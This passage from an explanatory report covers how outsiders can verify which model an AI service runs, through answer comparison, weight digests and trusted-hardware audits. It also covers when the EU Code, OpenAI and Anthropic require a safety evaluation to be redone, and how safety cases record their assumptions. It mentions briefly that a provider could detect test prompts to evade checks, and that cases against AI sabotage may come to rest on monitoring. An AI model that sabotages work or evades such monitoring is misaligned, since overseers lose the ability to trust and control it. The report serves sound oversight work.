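The difference may be innocent, because honest providers run the same model with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this by first finding the temperature at which the local copy best matches the service. It then counts the answers that still look unusual and compares that count with the count from honest setups. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services it tested. With a few hundred test requests, which cost cents in total, it could also detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

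Small samples can miss partial substitution. If 10% of requests are randomly routed to a substitute model, the chance that none of 20 test requests reaches it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even when a request does reach the substitute, the answer may look ordinary.

Both tests need a local copy of the model, so they work only for models whose weights are available. For other models, an outsider can save answers from the time of the evaluation and look for changes later, but can't tell whether the weights, the prompt or a filter caused a change. A provider that knows the method might also recognize the test prompts and send them to the right model. The rank test's developers haven't tried it against such a provider.

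Comparing digests is more exact, but it requires access to the files, and a provider could publish the digest of one file and run another. Trusted hardware can address this by running programs in an isolated area and signing a report of what it loaded, a form of the remote attestation described earlier. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test program and the test questions into such an area, running the test, and publishing the signed result in a public register. Users can then check that they are talking to a model that passed. The company doesn't have to reveal its weights, nor the auditor its questions. The researchers built a prototype with Llama-3.1.

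| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | the service differs from the tested model by more than honest setups do | which part changed, or that rare answers are the same |
| Digest of the weights | two sets of files are identical | that the service uses those files, or which prompt and filters it adds |
| Evaluation in trusted hardware | these weights got this result on this test | that the test was good, or anything about software outside the signed report |

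Cai and colleagues note that trusted hardware involves trade-offs with speed and depends on providers adopting it. Identity tests that tolerate honest differences may pass a model whose cache was compressed to save money, even though compression can change which requests the model refuses. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that the safety result still applies.

### What reopens an evaluation

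The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It concerns only the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A company that follows the chapter sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

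OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are the companies' own rules for severe risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026.

| | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a new assessment | a material change in abilities, tendencies, tools or use; a serious incident; better test methods | a significant change in deployment that existing reports no longer reasonably cover; an unexpectedly large gain in ability | a model significantly more capable than all those already analyzed |
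| When it is due | before release for a deliberate change, otherwise within a reasonable time | before deployment | at public release, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| What the company may reuse | assessments that are still appropriate; exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models | results for a model below the "High" threshold, for most versions derived from it | a joint analysis of similar models, with reasons for grouping them |
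| How long it lasts | six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | no fixed period | until the next Risk Report, due every three to six months |

Anthropic's policy requires an analysis outside the regular cycle based on capability and risk. It doesn't require one if a new version of a public model refuses fewer harmful requests but isn't significantly more capable. The next Risk Report has to cover that model and any noteworthy change in safeguards, but by then people may have used it for months. The Code would require an assessment before release if the change was deliberate and materially undermined the case for the model's safety.

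The Code's six-month limit also has exceptions. A company needn't renew the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. But an evaluation can become outdated even when the model hasn't changed. The company must still update the report if testing methods improve enough to cast doubt on it, and OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum because a better harness may later get better performance from the same weights.

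A model must meet three conditions to count as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk. The company must foresee no materially different way the harm could occur. The model must score no higher than a safe reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. This last condition matters for a quantized model, which might be slightly less capable but also refuse less often.

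The exemption's reliability depends on the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the Code's full assessment, provided that the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. During that time, the exempted model can stay on sale even though the comparison that justified its exemption is no longer valid.

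### Safety cases that record their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. Suppose a shop has an agent that reads orders and drafts refunds for its staff to send. Part of the safety case might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What reopens the claim |
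|---|---|---|---|
| the agent can't send money | a check of its permissions | it can only read and draft | a new tool or permission |
| it doesn't reveal other customers' data | a test with 500 requests | weights, prompt and harness are as tested | a change in any of them |
| staff catch wrong drafts | a trial with planted errors | staff read every draft | staff start reading only a sample |

If the shop lets the agent send small refunds itself, the first claim is no longer true. The third claim needs new evidence because staff no longer see every refund. The test behind the second claim remains valid if adding the new tool doesn't change the prompt or harness, but it probably will. As with stored test results, the shop can keep the evidence that the change doesn't affect. It also has to reconsider the overall conclusion, since a mistake can now cost money directly.

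A safety case may offer alternatives. OpenAI's framework has roughly this form for severe harm:

```
acceptable  ⇐  the model is too weak to cause the harm
               ∨ the safeguards are sufficient
```

OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes or quantizes a model below its High threshold. The changed model may refuse less, but the argument for its safety rests on its limited capabilities, so the argument holds as long as the model hasn't become much more capable. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and not smaller harms such as a leak of a shop's customer data. Once a model crosses the threshold, the argument has to rest on safeguards, and if refusals are among them, a quantized version needs its own test.

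A safety case based on what a model can't do stops holding as the model improves. Anthropic expects that the case that AI systems won't commit sabotage could at first rely heavily on their limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably have to draw on monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about how the systems tend to behave.

The EU Code requires something close to a maintained safety case. A Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, the company has grounds to update the report. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how it meets such legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) also promises to record these conditions. Someone still has to notice when one occurs. Software can detect a changed prompt by comparing its digest every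 hour, but finding out that staff have stopped reading every draft takes a person or a separate measurement.

### Whether two models behave alike

One objection to tying an evaluation to digests is that they can't show whether two models behave alike, which is what a company wants to know before it reuses a result. Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a new digest but may not change any answers, while compressing the cache can change many answers without changing the digest of the weights.

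The objection is right, but a digest still identifies what the testers examined. If the digests and the other recorded facts all match, the company can rely on the result, subject to the model's randomness, without having to argue that the two models are similar. If one differs, the result may still apply, but the company must show why. This causes some needless retesting, which a company can reduce by agreeing in advance which changes need only a short test.

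Another reply is to compare behavior directly. This requires care, since finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose a changed model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests. The highest harmful rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence follows from

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

With 300 requests, the true rate of harmful answers could still be 1%, or 10,000 in a million similar requests. This limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A comparison should give both versions the same requests and count changes in each direction, because Mixtral's refusal rate alone would not have shown 75 changed answers.

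The Code in effect treats similarity between model versions as a judgment about one risk at a time, with a margin for error. Two versions may be similar enough in their biology capabilities but not in how they handle customer data. The judgment is itself evidence, and if its record includes the digests of both versions, the tests, the margin and the risk, the company can tell when a further change to either version requires a new judgment.
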